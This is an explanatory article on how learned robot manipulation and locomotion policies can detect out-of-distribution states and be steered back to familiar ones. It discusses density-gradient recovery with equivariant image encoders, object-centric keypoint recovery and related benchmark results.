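# Recovering learned robot policies from out-of-distribution states at deployment

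## Why learned policies fail away from their training data

A learned robot policy is a function, usually a neural network, that takes in the robot's current situation and outputs its next movement. Engineers fit the function to recorded data, and it tends to work in situations that resemble those recordings. A push, a displaced object or an unusual starting pose can put the robot in a situation the data doesn't cover, where the policy may output movements that take it even further from the data. Recovery methods detect such a situation while the robot is running and return the robot to one the data covers, so that the original policy, called the base policy, can finish the task. The rule or second network that brings the robot back is called the recovery policy.

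### Behaviour cloning and compounding error

A state describes the robot and its surroundings at one instant. It may be a list of joint angles and object positions, or an image if the robot works from a camera. An action is the command for the next fraction of a second, for example a shift of the gripper by one centimetre. A demonstration is a recording of one run of the task controlled by a person, called the expert. It contains the sequence of states and the expert's action in each. In *Back to the Manifold*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022) recorded 120 demonstrations in which an ABB YuMi robot picks up a small plastic cylinder and drops it into a larger one. The operator steered the gripper with a virtual-reality controller, sending ten commands a second, while a fixed camera captured the images. The dataset has 5,526 steps, or roughly nine minutes of motion.

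Behaviour cloning turns such recordings into a policy by supervised learning. Write π(s) for the action the policy outputs in state s, and a for the action the expert took there. Training adjusts the network to make

Σ ‖π(s) − a‖²

as small as possible, where the sum runs over every recorded pair (s, a). The method needs no reward and no model of the physics, and it never has to try anything out on the robot. But the sum contains only recorded states. What the network outputs anywhere else is a by-product of the fit.

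Suppose the demonstrations all move a gripper along a straight line to a cup, and the cloned policy drifts 1 mm to the left at each step. The error grows because each step to the left makes the camera image less like any recorded one and the policy's output less accurate. If each step adds 1 mm plus a fifth of the offset so far, the offset after n steps is 5(1.2ⁿ − 1) mm, or 26 mm after 10 steps and 187 mm after 20. With a constant error of 1 mm per step, it would be only 20 mm after 20 steps. A policy that had the same 1 mm drift but cancelled a fifth of the offset at each step would never stray more than 5 mm. The demonstrations contain no example of that correction because the expert never left the line.

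Roboticists use the term compounding error when a policy's early mistakes lead to more mistakes. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) describes it as the gap between the policy's error on the expert's states, which training measures, and its error along the path it follows itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) give the classic bound on that gap in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. If a policy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average over T steps, because one early mistake can spoil all the steps that remain. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, a policy would average 0.1 mistakes per run if no mistake led to another, but the bound is 10, which some problems reach.

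That analysis counts actions as right or wrong, which suits discrete choices better than a gripper's continuous motion. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, prove a harsher result. In some control problems, the error of any smooth, deterministic policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though the physical system damps out disturbances when left alone. The proof uses two systems that look the same in the expert's data, and whatever the learner imitates will destabilise one of them. In their simulation of such a system, ordinary squared-error cloning performed worse in the long run than sending no commands at all. A diffusion policy, which produces actions by removing noise from a random sample in many small steps, performed better, and executing four or eight actions in a row helped further. In theory,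 plain cloning can also avoid the exponential growth in error if the expert's own trajectories spread widely enough.

These are worst cases, and modern policies use the remedies that make them less severe. But all of this concerns drift that begins with the policy's own errors. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, note that a policy can also leave its training data by chance, as when a run starts in a new state, or through outside disturbances such as wind or a human hand. Better imitation does not prevent these disturbances. A safety system can also be the disturbance. In *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026), the arm dodges people who come close, which takes it away from the demonstrations.

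### What counts as out of distribution

Mao and colleagues define the problem strictly, as one where the robot can reach a state to which the dataset assigns zero density. Density means how closely the recorded states are packed around a point. One can estimate it by counting the recorded states within a small distance of that point, then dividing by the total number of recorded states and by the size of the neighbourhood. Taken literally, a zero-density rule would label almost every new state out-of-distribution (OOD), since no two camera images are identical. Working systems therefore fit a smooth estimate, called the training density, and treat a state as OOD when the estimate falls below a threshold. States that the data covers well are in-distribution.

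The term has no agreed definition, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, point out, and it covers two different questions. One compares whole populations: do the situations the robot meets in use have the same distribution as those in training? The usual yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log (P(x) / Q(x)),

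where P is the training distribution and Q the one met in deployment. It is zero when the two agree and grows as Q gives less weight to situations that were common in training. Gao, Li and Figueroa (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning*, define OOD this way, as a divergence above a threshold.

A robot in the middle of a task needs to know whether the training data covers its current state, and a small divergence between the training and deployment distributions doesn't establish this. Suppose every demonstration starts with a bottle on the left half of a table, but in use one bottle in a hundred stands on the right. The divergence is only log(1/0.99), about 0.01, even though the data contains no demonstrations that start with the bottle on the right. The robot also can't work out the deployment distribution Q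 from a single image. While running, Gao and colleagues' program instead evaluates the training density at the object's current position.

Distance from the training data is another way, besides density, to judge at run time whether a state is out of distribution. Distances between raw camera images can mislead, because a passing shadow changes thousands of pixels while a gripper one centimetre out of place changes few. An encoder network can compress each image into a short list of numbers, called its code, in which the features that matter for the task carry more weight. The space of these codes is the latent space. *Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) defines the latent OOD score as the squared distance from the current image's code to the nearest code of an expert image.

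The remaining common measure, epistemic uncertainty, is estimated from the model instead of the data. It is uncertainty that comes from having too few examples, as opposed to randomness in the input that more examples would not remove. Several networks trained on the same recordings agree where the recordings constrain their outputs and tend to disagree elsewhere. In *SeRO*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2023) get similar disagreement from one network by running it repeatedly with different random units switched off. This measure is indirect and can fail without warning. Sinha and colleagues note that image classifiers are often confidently wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

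### Moving the robot, the object or the body

The designer of a recovery system first has to determine what is out of place, and the easiest case is the robot itself. Reichlin and colleagues pushed the gripper in a random direction at the start of the pick-and-drop task and left the cylinder where the cloned policy could normally handle it. The cloned policy then completed 10% of runs on its own and 70% with a recovery policy. The robot's actions move the gripper directly, so a direction back to the training data is already close to a command. When only the starting pose is wrong, an even simpler method may be enough. In *Retrieve to Act* (2026), a diffusion model trained on the starting poses in the demonstrations generates a valid one, and the arm moves there before the task begins.

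A displaced object is harder to recover from, since the robot cannot directly control the object's position. Gao and colleagues gave a Franka arm 115 demonstrations of picking up a bottle from one region of a table. The base policy succeeded in 60% of trials inside that region and in none outside it, where the arm moved towards the bottle but never reached it. Returning the gripper to a familiar position would not have helped, because the bottle would still have been outside the region. The arm has to reach outside the region, grasp the bottle and bring it back.

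In the third case, the robot's body is in a posture it never trained in. Kim and colleagues trained four simulated walking robots, ending each training run as soon as the robot fell or flipped, and then started them on the floor or upside down. The average score of the two-legged runner HalfCheetah fell from about 11,900 to −635, and that of the four-legged Ant fell from 5,555 to below 1. Getting up is a different skill from running, and it may require indirect movements. After retraining, HalfCheetah righted itself by shaking its legs to build up rotation and then tumbling over.

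Newer and larger policies have narrowed these gaps unevenly. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models, which map camera images and a written instruction to robot actions, on altered versions of a suite of simulated manipulation tasks called LIBERO. The model π0 completed 94.2% of the original tasks, 70.4% with changed object layouts and only 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. For π0 and several other models, adding objects to the table lowered success only slightly, while moving the target object lowered it a great deal. In results gathered in *ΔWAM* (2026), the model X-VLA completed 89.7% of tasks with altered arm poses but 71.8% with altered layouts, while π0.5, a successor to π0, completed 77.5% and 85.7%. The same comparison lists a rerun of π0 at 40.8% with altered arm poses, compared with the earlier 6.6%, so single figures deserve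 some caution. *E0.5* (2026) reaches 88.8% over all the alterations and 83.7% on arm poses, one of its two weakest categories.

Both kinds of alteration are in place before the run begins. Current policies still do much worse from states that arise halfway through a task. *RoboRecover* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took runs that had gone wrong, replayed the recorded actions in a simulator up to the point of trouble, and let six policies continue from there. On LIBERO, all six succeeded at least 85% of the time from normal starts, but the best success rate from the troubled states was 64.4%. One policy fell from 98.8% to 48.0%. Selection explains part of the drop, since the benchmark keeps only states from which four reference policies succeeded in 2 to 18 of 20 attempts. Selection less easily explains why the policy with the highest score from normal starts was not the best at recovering.

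### Recovery, prevention and wider data

Recovery is one of three responses to this problem. Engineers can widen the training data, by adding noise while the expert demonstrates or by collecting corrective demonstrations in the states the policy itself reaches. They can also try to keep the robot out of unfamiliar states by penalising actions that lead towards them. Recovery begins once the robot has entered such a state or is about to. Kim and colleagues treat prevention and recovery as complementary, which seems right, since no penalty on the robot's own actions will stop a person from bumping into it. Widening the data has a drawback, Sun and Song argue, because precise imitation needs consistent, expert-quality recordings while robustness needs varied and often clumsy ones, and a single dataset serves both badly. They train the base policy on expert data alone and use the clumsy data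 for a separate module that returns the robot to familiar states.

Policies trained with offline reinforcement learning can also fail away from their training data. This method also learns from a fixed dataset, but one with rewards, and it trains a network to estimate how much reward will follow each action. The estimate can be far too high for actions absent from the data, so most methods constrain the policy to stay close to the recorded actions. This constraint compares the policy's action in each recorded state with the dataset's actions for that state. A push can move the robot into a state absent from the dataset, where there is no recorded action to stay close to. Mao and colleagues add that training updates the policy only on recorded states, so its output in the new state is untrained and can carry the robot still further away. The constraint makes the robot less likely to leave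 the data through its own actions, but it does not teach the robot to return unless the designer adds training on artificially disturbed states, as some offline methods do.

### The four jobs of a recovery system

Any recovery system has to detect that the current state lies outside the data, choose a direction back, turn that direction into actions the robot can carry out, and return control to the base policy. The bottle example shows why these are separate jobs. Gao and colleagues' system estimates the bottle's position from the camera and starts recovery if the training density there is low. It then plans to move the bottle along the density gradient, the direction in which the density rises fastest. The robot can move the bottle only with its arm, so a planner delays the bottle's planned path until the gripper is near enough, and a second network, trained on the same demonstrations,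 converts the path into arm movements. The base policy takes over once the density at the bottle's position reaches the threshold. With this system, the robot completed 70% of the trials that the base policy had failed every time.

How hard each job is depends on the displacement. Turning a direction into an action is almost trivial for a pushed gripper, but it is most of the difficulty for a walker on its back, because knowing that upright is better does not determine which leg movements will get it there. The last job, the handover, can be gradual. Reichlin and colleagues mix the two policies' actions, giving the base policy more weight as the density rises. A hard switch is simpler, but if it happens at the edge of the covered region, one more small error by the base policy can put the robot outside again.

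## Following the gradient of training-data density

If a push has displaced only the gripper, the robot can recover by moving it back to positions that the demonstrations cover densely. Reichlin and colleagues do this from camera images alone. They train an encoder whose codes move in step with the gripper, estimate the density of the demonstrations in the space of codes, and use the density gradient, multiplied by a constant, as the robot's command. The recovery policy needs no training of its own because its output is calculated directly from the encoder and the density estimate.

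### An encoder that tracks the gripper

The encoder E turns a camera image s into a code E(s), which has three numbers for a gripper that moves in three directions. An action a changes the image from s to s′. The aim is for the code to change by exactly that action:

E(s′) = E(s) + a

An encoder with this property is an equivariant encoder. If the gripper moves 1 cm to the right, one number in the code rises by 1 cm and the other two stay the same, however many pixels have changed. Training minimises

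Σ ‖E(s′) − E(s) − a‖²

over recorded steps, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image. A network that gave every image the same code would do badly, since each term would then equal ‖a‖².

The codes represent positions even though the loss contains no measured positions. Each action adds the vector a to both the code and the gripper's true position, so the difference between the two never changes. If actions can take the gripper from any place to any other, that difference is the same throughout the workspace, so distances and directions between codes match those in the room. An extra term in the loss fixes the difference by placing the robot's initial configuration at zero. When Reichlin and colleagues plotted the demonstrations as codes, the plot preserved the shape of the table and the relative positions of the objects.

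The encoder is trained on data separate from the demonstrations. An operator steered the arm as evenly as possible through the workspace along six trajectories totaling 1,741 steps, or about three minutes. The arm also touched and moved the small cylinder so that the images would show it in many places. In the loss, the target change in the code is the same wherever the cylinder stands, which trains the encoder to ignore the cylinder.

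Even coverage is essential because the recovery policy relies on the codes in states where the demonstrations have no data. An encoder trained only on the demonstrations would be out of distribution once the gripper left the demonstrated states, and its codes could be wrong in any direction. The exploratory trajectories therefore limit how far the gripper can be from the demonstrations and still return.

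On a real arm the equation holds only approximately. The operator's commands are velocities, but the resulting movement also depends on the arm's current speed and joint angles. A single image doesn't fully show either. These errors don't accumulate during a run because the encoder computes each code afresh from the current image.

A robot arm with accurate joint sensors can do without the learned encoder, because it can calculate its gripper's position from the joint angles, and that position satisfies the equation without any training. The encoder is more useful when joint readings are missing or unreliable, as in Reichlin and colleagues' setting, where the image is the robot's only information about its state.

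### Fitting a density to the demonstrations

The fixed encoder maps each of the 5,526 recorded steps of the pick-and-drop task to a point in space. A single density over all these points would be too crude, because the right place for the gripper depends on where the small cylinder stands. For example, a gripper near the left edge of the table is on course only if the cylinder is there.

Reichlin and colleagues therefore use a mixture density network (MDN). This is a neural network that takes some context as input and outputs a density made of several Gaussian bumps:

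ρ(z) = Σ wᵢ N(z; μᵢ, σᵢ)

Here z is a code, μᵢ is the centre of a bump, σᵢ is its width along each axis and wᵢ is its weight. A row of bumps can approximate a curved path. Training minimises the average of −log ρ(z) over the recorded codes, which raises the density where the gripper went during the demonstrations.

The context consists of the first image of the run and the state of the gripper, open or closed. The first image shows where the cylinder is without showing where the gripper will go. In every training example, the current image would show the gripper at the position whose density the network has to raise, so the network could lower its loss by placing one narrow bump wherever the gripper appears. Narrowing a bump from 5 cm to 1 mm raises the density at its centre 50-fold along each axis, so training would strongly favour this shortcut. After a push, the bump would move with the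 gripper, and every position would count as familiar.

The gripper's state is necessary because the same position can be right at one stage of the task and wrong at another. For example, a gripper halfway to the large cylinder is on course only if it is holding the small cylinder.

If someone moves the small cylinder during the run, the density, which is based on the first image, still describes the approach to the cylinder's old position, so the recovery policy pulls the gripper there. A builder could update the density by taking a new image whenever the arm is out of view, but the published method does not do this.

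MDNs are also hard to train. *Overcoming Limitations of Mixture Density Networks* (Makansi, Ilg and colleagues, 2019) describes unstable training and mode collapse, in which the network stops representing some of the distinct possibilities in its data. Mode collapse could cause a recovery system to treat a good approach to the object as out of distribution. Makansi and colleagues instead train a network to predict several samples, apply the loss only to the best one, and then group the samples into bumps. Reichlin and colleagues kept the MDN and stabilised it by adding a second output that reconstructs the input image, which forces the inner layers to retain what the image shows.

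Even a well-trained mixture can send the gripper towards the farther of two bumps when they differ in width, because the gradient points towards the bump with the steeper slope at the gripper's position. Suppose two equally weighted bumps have centres 1 m apart and standard deviations of 0.05 m and 0.20 m. A gripper between them, 0.30 m from the narrow bump's centre and 0.70 m from the broad one's, will move towards the broad one, whose density at that point is about 36,000 times as high.

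### From gradient to motor command

The recovery policy is a single line:

π_R(s) = η ∇ρ(E(s))

∇ρ is the density gradient and η is a constant, which Reichlin and colleagues set to 0.05. To see why this gives a sensible movement, let z be the current code. After an action a, the code is z + a, and for a small action the density there is approximately

ρ(z + a) ≈ ρ(z) + a · ∇ρ(z).

For actions of a given size, the product on the right is largest when the action a points along the gradient. A small movement of the gripper therefore raises the density most when it is in that direction.

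The derivation depends on action a changing the code from z to z + a. With an ordinary encoder, the gradient would still describe a desirable change in the code, but not which action produces it. For example, one number in the code might depend on both the gripper's height and the lighting. The designer would then need a dynamics model to predict how each action changes the code. The equivariant encoder makes that model unnecessary because the effect of every action on the code is known in advance.

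It also removes the need for examples of recovery. Reichlin and colleagues contrast their method with an earlier one that learned the way back to the task's usual states from deliberately perturbed points. Their own data contain no such examples. Their method uses the exploratory trajectories to determine where the gripper is, the demonstrations to determine where it should be, and the gradient to move it there.

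During a run, the program encodes each new camera image, evaluates the density and its gradient at that code, and computes one action from the base policy and another from the recovery policy. It blends the two actions using a sigmoid weight that rises with the density, and the robot carries out the result. The gradient concerns only position, so the command to open or close the gripper has to come from the base policy.

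### The length of the gradient

The gradient's direction is usually right, but its length makes a poor guide to how far the robot should move. A one-dimensional example shows why. Suppose the demonstrated positions follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation σ of 0.05 m, and let x be the gripper's distance from the centre. The density is

ρ(x) = exp(−x²/2σ²) / (σ√(2π)),

and the length of its gradient is (x/σ²) ρ(x). The log-density gradient is the density gradient divided by the density, so its length is just x/σ².

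| Distance from centre | Length of density gradient | Length of log-density gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | 97 | 20 |
| 0.20 m | 0.21 | 80 |
| 0.30 m | 0.000015 | 120 |

The density gradient is largest one standard deviation from the centre, at 0.05 m, and is almost zero at 0.20 m. A recovery policy that follows it therefore moves fastest when the gripper is nearly back and barely moves when the gripper is far away. If the designer chooses η so that the largest step is 1 cm, then at ten steps a second the gripper takes about a minute to get from 0.20 m to 0.10 m from the centre. From 0.30 m it takes nearly a week. Raising η doesn't solve the problem, because a value large enough to give a 1 cm step at 0.30 m would also produce a 66 km step at 0.05 m.

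The log-density gradient grows in proportion to the distance. Multiplying it by 0.00025 m², a tenth of the variance σ², gives steps that each cover a tenth of the remaining distance, such as 3 cm at 0.30 m and 0.5 cm at 0.05 m. The gripper gets from 0.30 m to within 0.10 m in 11 steps, or about a second.

Reichlin and colleagues follow the plain density gradient. Their displaced gripper always got back to the training data, so the fitted bumps must have been wide enough for the displacements they tried, but they do not report how large those were. A builder who expects larger displacements would do better to use the log-density gradient with a cap on the speed.

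The published value of η, 0.05, is also of little use elsewhere because it depends on the units. In three dimensions, density has units of m⁻³ and its gradient has units of m⁻⁴. To produce a command in metres, η must therefore have units of m⁵, and switching to centimetres multiplies its value by 10¹⁰. The paper does not state the units of its actions. With the log-density gradient, the constant has units of area, and the variance of the data gives a natural scale for it.

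Researchers in computer vision met the same problem much earlier when they looked for peaks in a density. Comaniciu and Meer, in *Mean Shift Analysis and Applications*, point out that a move along the gradient is certain to lead uphill only if the step is infinitesimal. A longer step can overshoot. The procedure they analyse, mean shift, avoids the choice of a step size by moving to a weighted average of the data points:

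m(x) = Σ kᵢxᵢ / Σ kᵢ − x, with kᵢ = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2h²)

Here m(x) is the step from position x, the xᵢ are the recorded points, and h is the distance over which a point has influence. The step equals h² times the gradient of the log of the density formed by placing a Gaussian of width h on every recorded point. Comaniciu and Meer (2002) prove in *Mean Shift* that the procedure converges and that the density never falls from one step to the next. They also show that with Gaussian weights the angle between successive steps is always less than 90 degrees, which makes the path smooth.

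A robot can apply mean shift directly to its demonstration codes, without an MDN, if it uses only recordings that match the object's current position. Far from the data, the nearest recorded point dominates the average. For example, with recorded points at 0 and 0.05 m and h = 0.05 m, mean shift moves a gripper from 0.30 m to 0.0498 m, almost exactly to the nearer point. A 25 cm step is too large for one command, but a shorter step in the same direction also increases the density. Weights that drop to zero beyond a fixed distance are less suitable because they give no direction to a gripper with no recorded point within that distance.

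Gao and colleagues met the problem in their bottle experiments and kept the direction of the density gradient while changing its length. If g is the original length, they use

exp((c − g)/b),

where c and b are constants that the designer sets. Far from the data, g is almost zero and the new length approaches its maximum, exp(c/b), so the planned movement has a steady speed instead of dying out. As the object comes closer, g rises and the movement slows down.

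They justify the formula by arguing that the gradient lengthens as the density rises. For a single Gaussian, this holds only until the state is within one standard deviation of the centre. Closer in, the gradient shrinks to zero, so the formula speeds the movement up again. The density at one standard deviation is 61% of its peak, so handing over to the base policy at a threshold below that figure ends recovery before the speed starts to rise. A designer who sets a higher threshold should change the formula or use the log-density gradient.

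Neither correction adds information about regions without data. Some networks learn the log-density gradient directly, as diffusion models do. *Generative Modeling by Estimating Gradients of the Data Distribution* (2019) explains why these estimates can fail far from the data, where a recovery policy needs them most. Training averages the squared error over the data, so regions without data contribute nothing, and in the paper's illustration the estimate is reliable only near the density's peaks. Diffusion models reduce the problem by training on data with added noise, which puts examples in otherwise empty regions. A Gaussian mixture's gradient always points towards its bumps, but far from them its direction and length depend on the assumption that the bumps have Gaussian tails.

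### Results on the ABB YuMi

Reichlin and colleagues ran all their experiments on the real robot, comparing the base policy with and without recovery. In the table, a run counts as complete if the robot dropped the small cylinder into the large one or, in the last row, pushed it all the way to the large one.

| Experiment | Base policy alone: grasped | Base policy alone: completed | With recovery: grasped | With recovery: completed |
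|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick-and-drop | 25% | 25% | 70% | 55% |
| Pick-and-drop, time-shifted actions | 0% | 0% | 70% | 50% |
| Pick-and-drop, gripper displaced by hand | 30% | 10% | 100% | 70% |
| Pushing | – | 20% | – | 25% |

The paper gives the number of trials only for the first experiment, which had 20. No one disturbed the robot in those runs, so recovery had to correct the base policy's own errors. Recovery raised the number of completed runs from 5 to 11, a gain large enough to take seriously even though 20 trials leave wide confidence intervals. With recovery, the robot failed in three runs after grasping the cylinder, whereas the base policy alone completed every run in which it grasped the cylinder. The base policy had trouble reaching the cylinder accurately, and the density gradient helped with that.

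The base policy was weak by present standards, failing in three out of four ordinary runs. That left a lot of room for recovery to improve the results, and a stronger policy would leave less.

In the second experiment, Reichlin and colleagues trained the base policy on the same demonstrations, but shifted every action by one step relative to its image to imitate a delayed camera. The resulting policy never grasped the cylinder on its own, but with recovery it did almost as well as the policy trained on correct data. The shift didn't affect the recovery method, because the density depends on the recorded images and the encoder is trained on separate data.

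This is the most puzzling result in the paper. If recovery only returned the gripper to places where the base policy works, it could not rescue a policy that failed every time. Reichlin and colleagues point out that a shift of one step changes the actions only slightly, so the policy still moves in roughly the right way. Recovery may have corrected the remaining small errors.

The density may also encode much of the task itself. People tend to slow down when they grasp something, so the recorded positions probably cluster around the small cylinder, and the gradient draws an open gripper there. Once the gripper closes, the density for carrying takes over and draws the gripper towards the large cylinder. The base policy would then need to do little more than open and close the gripper at about the right time. A run in which only the recovery policy steered would have helped to separate these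 explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

The displacement test gives the clearest evidence that recovery works after an outside disturbance. With recovery, the robot grasped the cylinder every time. Placing the cylinder only where the base policy could complete the task isolates the effect of the displaced gripper, but it makes the test easier than the first experiment, in which the cylinder's position varied. The 70% completion rate here therefore doesn't show that the robot does better after a push than without one.

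For the pushing task, the robot had to insert the tip of its closed gripper into the small cylinder and push it to the large one. Reichlin and colleagues recorded 60 new demonstrations with 3,895 steps and trained a new base policy and a new density on them, but kept the encoder from the first task. The success rate rose from 20% to 25%, which they cite as evidence that one encoder can serve several tasks. That is plausible, since the arm, the camera and the table were the same, but the rise is weak support. If this experiment also had 20 trials, it amounts to one additional success.

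The paper does not explain why recovery helped so little here. One possible reason is that inserting the tip may require accuracy to a few millimetres, while the density gradient approaches zero near the centre of a bump that could be several centimetres wide. Another is that the cylinder moves throughout the task, but the density still depends on the first image. If the cylinder slips to one side, the gradient can return the gripper to the demonstrated path, but the cylinder is no longer on it.

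### Rotations, new scenes and obstacles

In all these experiments, the gripper moved without turning. Many tasks require the robot to tilt or rotate an object, but the rule E(s′) = E(s) + a does not carry over to rotations in space. Additions can be done in any order, but turning a gripper 90 degrees about one axis and then 90 degrees about another gives a different result if the order is reversed. Reichlin and colleagues name rotations as a possible extension, which would require codes that combine the way rotations do.

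Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022) built such encoders in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*. A group is a set of movements that can be combined and undone, and in their encoder an action changes the code by the group's rule for combining movements. For a rotation, the network outputs three numbers that describe an axis and an angle, and a standard formula called the exponential map turns them into a rotation matrix. An action then multiplies this matrix by another instead of adding a vector to the code.

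The encoders were tested by applying a series of movements to the code of a starting image and checking whether the result was closer to the code of the true final image than to the codes of other images in a random batch of 32. After 20 rotations of simulated chairs, the true image's code was the closest in 94% of cases, compared with 78% for a method that had to learn how movements change the code. For a simulated robot that moved and turned on the floor of an apartment, the figures were 99% and 86%.

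These experiments tested the codes, not recovery. A recovery policy for rotations would also need a density over orientations, whose gradient gives an axis to turn about and a speed. The designer must know the group in advance, which is rarely a problem for a robot because its actions are known. The method of Marchetti and colleagues also assumes that every movement changes the image. A round tool spinning about its own axis looks the same at every angle, so no encoder could recover that angle from the camera image.

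Legged robots are further from the method's assumptions, because a command to a leg joint does not shift the body by a fixed amount. *Interactive Representation Learning* (Reichlin, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes the recovery method, also studies representations that preserve only the order of a robot's states in time. This weaker property applies to more systems and, under suitable conditions, is enough to estimate a good policy by reinforcement learning. But it does not provide a way to convert a density gradient into a motor command.

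The encoder works for new tasks as long as the scene stays the same, a restriction that applies even to a gripper that only translates. A shifted camera or a new piece of furniture changes the images, and the encoder may then misestimate the gripper's position. Repeating the exploratory trajectories takes only a few minutes, but someone has to notice that it is necessary. A temporary change can cause the same error, for example when the person who pushed the robot still has a hand in the picture.

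The density gradient also doesn't account for obstacles, so following it may drive the gripper into the rim of a container or the table. The gripper can also get stuck at a local maximum, a minor peak in density away from the positions that matter for the task. Reichlin and colleagues suggest more complex strategies than plain gradient ascent, mainly to make the movement smoother.

One strategy uses the gradient only to choose a destination and leaves the route to a planner. *Diffusing Trajectory Optimization Problems for Recovery During Multi-Finger Manipulation* (2025) does this for a robot hand with several fingers. Before the hand moves, a diffusion model trained on successful runs of the task starts its computation from the unfamiliar state and follows its learned gradient to a familiar one. The computation keeps some influence from the current state because the hand might have no easy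 way to reach a familiar state generated from scratch.

The program then tries several contact modes, which constrain how the fingers may touch the object during the return, and chooses the one that leads to the most probable state. A trajectory optimiser computes the movements. Because the planner handles the constraints, the designer does not need an encoder in which every direction corresponds to an action. But the method does need a model of how the fingers and the object move together, which the gripper experiments did not need.

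The density in the YuMi experiments covers the gripper's position but not the object's, so following its gradient cannot bring a displaced object back. In *Learning Geometric Representations of Objects via Interaction*, Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2023) extend the encoder to output a second code for an object. They assume that the object moves only when the robot touches it. If there was no contact during a step, training keeps the object's code the same before and after. If there was contact, the object must have been somewhere along the robot's path, so training pulls the object's code onto the line between the robot's old and new codes. Because the data contain no contact labels, a separate network measures how much the scene changed in each step, and a clustering algorithm divides the steps into those with and without contact.

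Under these assumptions, they prove that an ideal encoder recovers the positions of the robot and the object, up to one constant shift. In their tests, the codes captured positions better than a leading method for finding keypoints in images. A designer could fit a density to the object's codes and compute its gradient as before, which would show where the object should go. The robot could not use this gradient directly as a motor command, because its actions shift its own code by a known amount but affect the object's code only through contact.

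## Moving displaced objects back to familiar positions

As the bottle example showed, returning the gripper to familiar positions is no help when the object is what moved. Write g for the gripper's position and o for the object's. The training density of the two together is

ρ(g, o) = ρ(o) ρ(g | o),

where ρ(o) describes how often the object was near o in the demonstrations, and ρ(g | o) how often the gripper was near g at those moments. Moving the gripper changes only ρ(g | o). If the object stands where no demonstration had it, ρ(o) is almost zero, and no position of the gripper will bring the robot back to its training data.

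When the object is in a new place, the method of Reichlin and colleagues may also move the gripper almost anywhere. Their network estimates ρ(g | o) from the first camera image, and that image is itself out of distribution.

The robot can raise ρ(o) only by touching and moving the object. Object-Centric Recovery, a system by Gao and colleagues, does this without demonstrations beyond those used to train the base policy, but it needs a model of the object.

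### From the object's pose to a planned path

The system starts by estimating the object's pose, which means its position and orientation. In the bottle experiment, a program called Grounded-SAM marks the bottle's pixels in the image and another, FoundationPose, estimates the pose. The designer chooses a handful of points on the object, called keypoints. If pₖ is the place of keypoint k on the model and T is the current pose, the keypoint's place in the room is

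xₖ = T pₖ.

The program calculates keypoints from the pose, so they don't have to be visible features. Three keypoints that don't lie on one line are enough to determine position and orientation. Their coordinates are all in metres, whereas a density over poses would require weighting distances in metres against angles in degrees.

For each keypoint, Gao and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to its positions at every time step of every demonstration. The mixture is a fixed set of Gaussians that uses no neural network and takes no context as input. It covers where the object sat before the robot moved it, the paths along which the robot moved it, and where it ended up, so an object can count as in-distribution in any of these places.

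During a run, the program computes the density gradient for each keypoint. It replaces the gradient's length using the decreasing exponential described earlier. It then averages the resulting vectors into one, δ, and plans to have keypoint k at

xₖ + tαδ

after t steps, for t from 1 to L. The constant α sets the size of a step. The average of the keypoint densities decides whether recovery runs at all.

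Because every keypoint gets the same δ, the planned path can shift the object but never turn it. Suppose the demonstrations always show a rod with its red end on the left, and someone turns it around in place. The gradient at the red end points left and the gradient at the other end points right, so they cancel and the planned path leaves the rod where it is. The recovery policy stays active because the density is still low. Finding the combined rotation and shift that best fits the separate keypoint vectors could avoid this. Gao and colleagues' experiments hardly tested the problem, since the objects started at random angles in the demonstrations too and only their positions were new.

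### Turning the object's path into arm movements

Gao and colleagues train a network called a keypoint inverse policy to turn the planned path into arm movements. It does the reverse of a dynamics model, taking the path the object should follow and the gripper's current state and outputting the L actions that should produce that path. They train it on the demonstrations, which contain both the object's movement and the actions that caused it. The network is a diffusion policy that works on coordinates instead of images.

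If these coordinates were relative to the room, the inverse policy would be out of distribution whenever it was needed. Gao and colleagues therefore express each training segment in the object's frame. They multiply the keypoints, actions and gripper state by T₀⁻¹, where T₀ is the object's pose at the start of the segment, so that the object starts at the origin in a standard orientation.

For example, in a one-dimensional demonstration, a bottle starts at 0.30 m and the gripper at 0.40 m. The gripper moves to 0.30 m, grasps the bottle and carries it to 0.20 m. Measured from the bottle's starting position, the gripper moves from 0.10 m to 0 and then to −0.10 m. If the bottle instead starts at 0.80 m, far from any demonstration, and the gripper at 0.90 m, the network receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs. The program adds 0.80 m to convert the outputs back, so the arm grasps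 the bottle at 0.80 m and carries it to 0.70 m.

The frame also turns with the object. This probably helped in Push-T, a simulated task where a round pusher has to slide a T-shaped block onto a target. All the demonstrations pushed the block towards one fixed place, but the block started at random angles, so in its own frame the pushes went in many directions. If it had always started at the same angle, the data might have contained no push in the direction needed for recovery.

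Some states remain out of distribution even in the object's frame. If the gripper was never more than 40 cm from the bottle in the demonstrations, a gripper 70 cm away gives the inverse policy an unfamiliar input. The frame also leaves out gravity, the table and the limits of the arm's reach. If the bottle is lying on its side, a grasp demonstrated from directly above becomes one that approaches along the tabletop.

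### The planner's delay

No demonstration shows a bottle moving by itself, so Gao and colleagues delay the planned path to give the gripper time to arrive. They replace t in the path by max(0, t − D), where the delay D depends on the distance d between gripper and object:

D(d) = L (1 − (d − d_min) / (d_max − d_min)),

rounded down and kept between 0 and L. The designer chooses d_min and d_max as the smallest and largest distances at which the robot can manipulate the object effectively.

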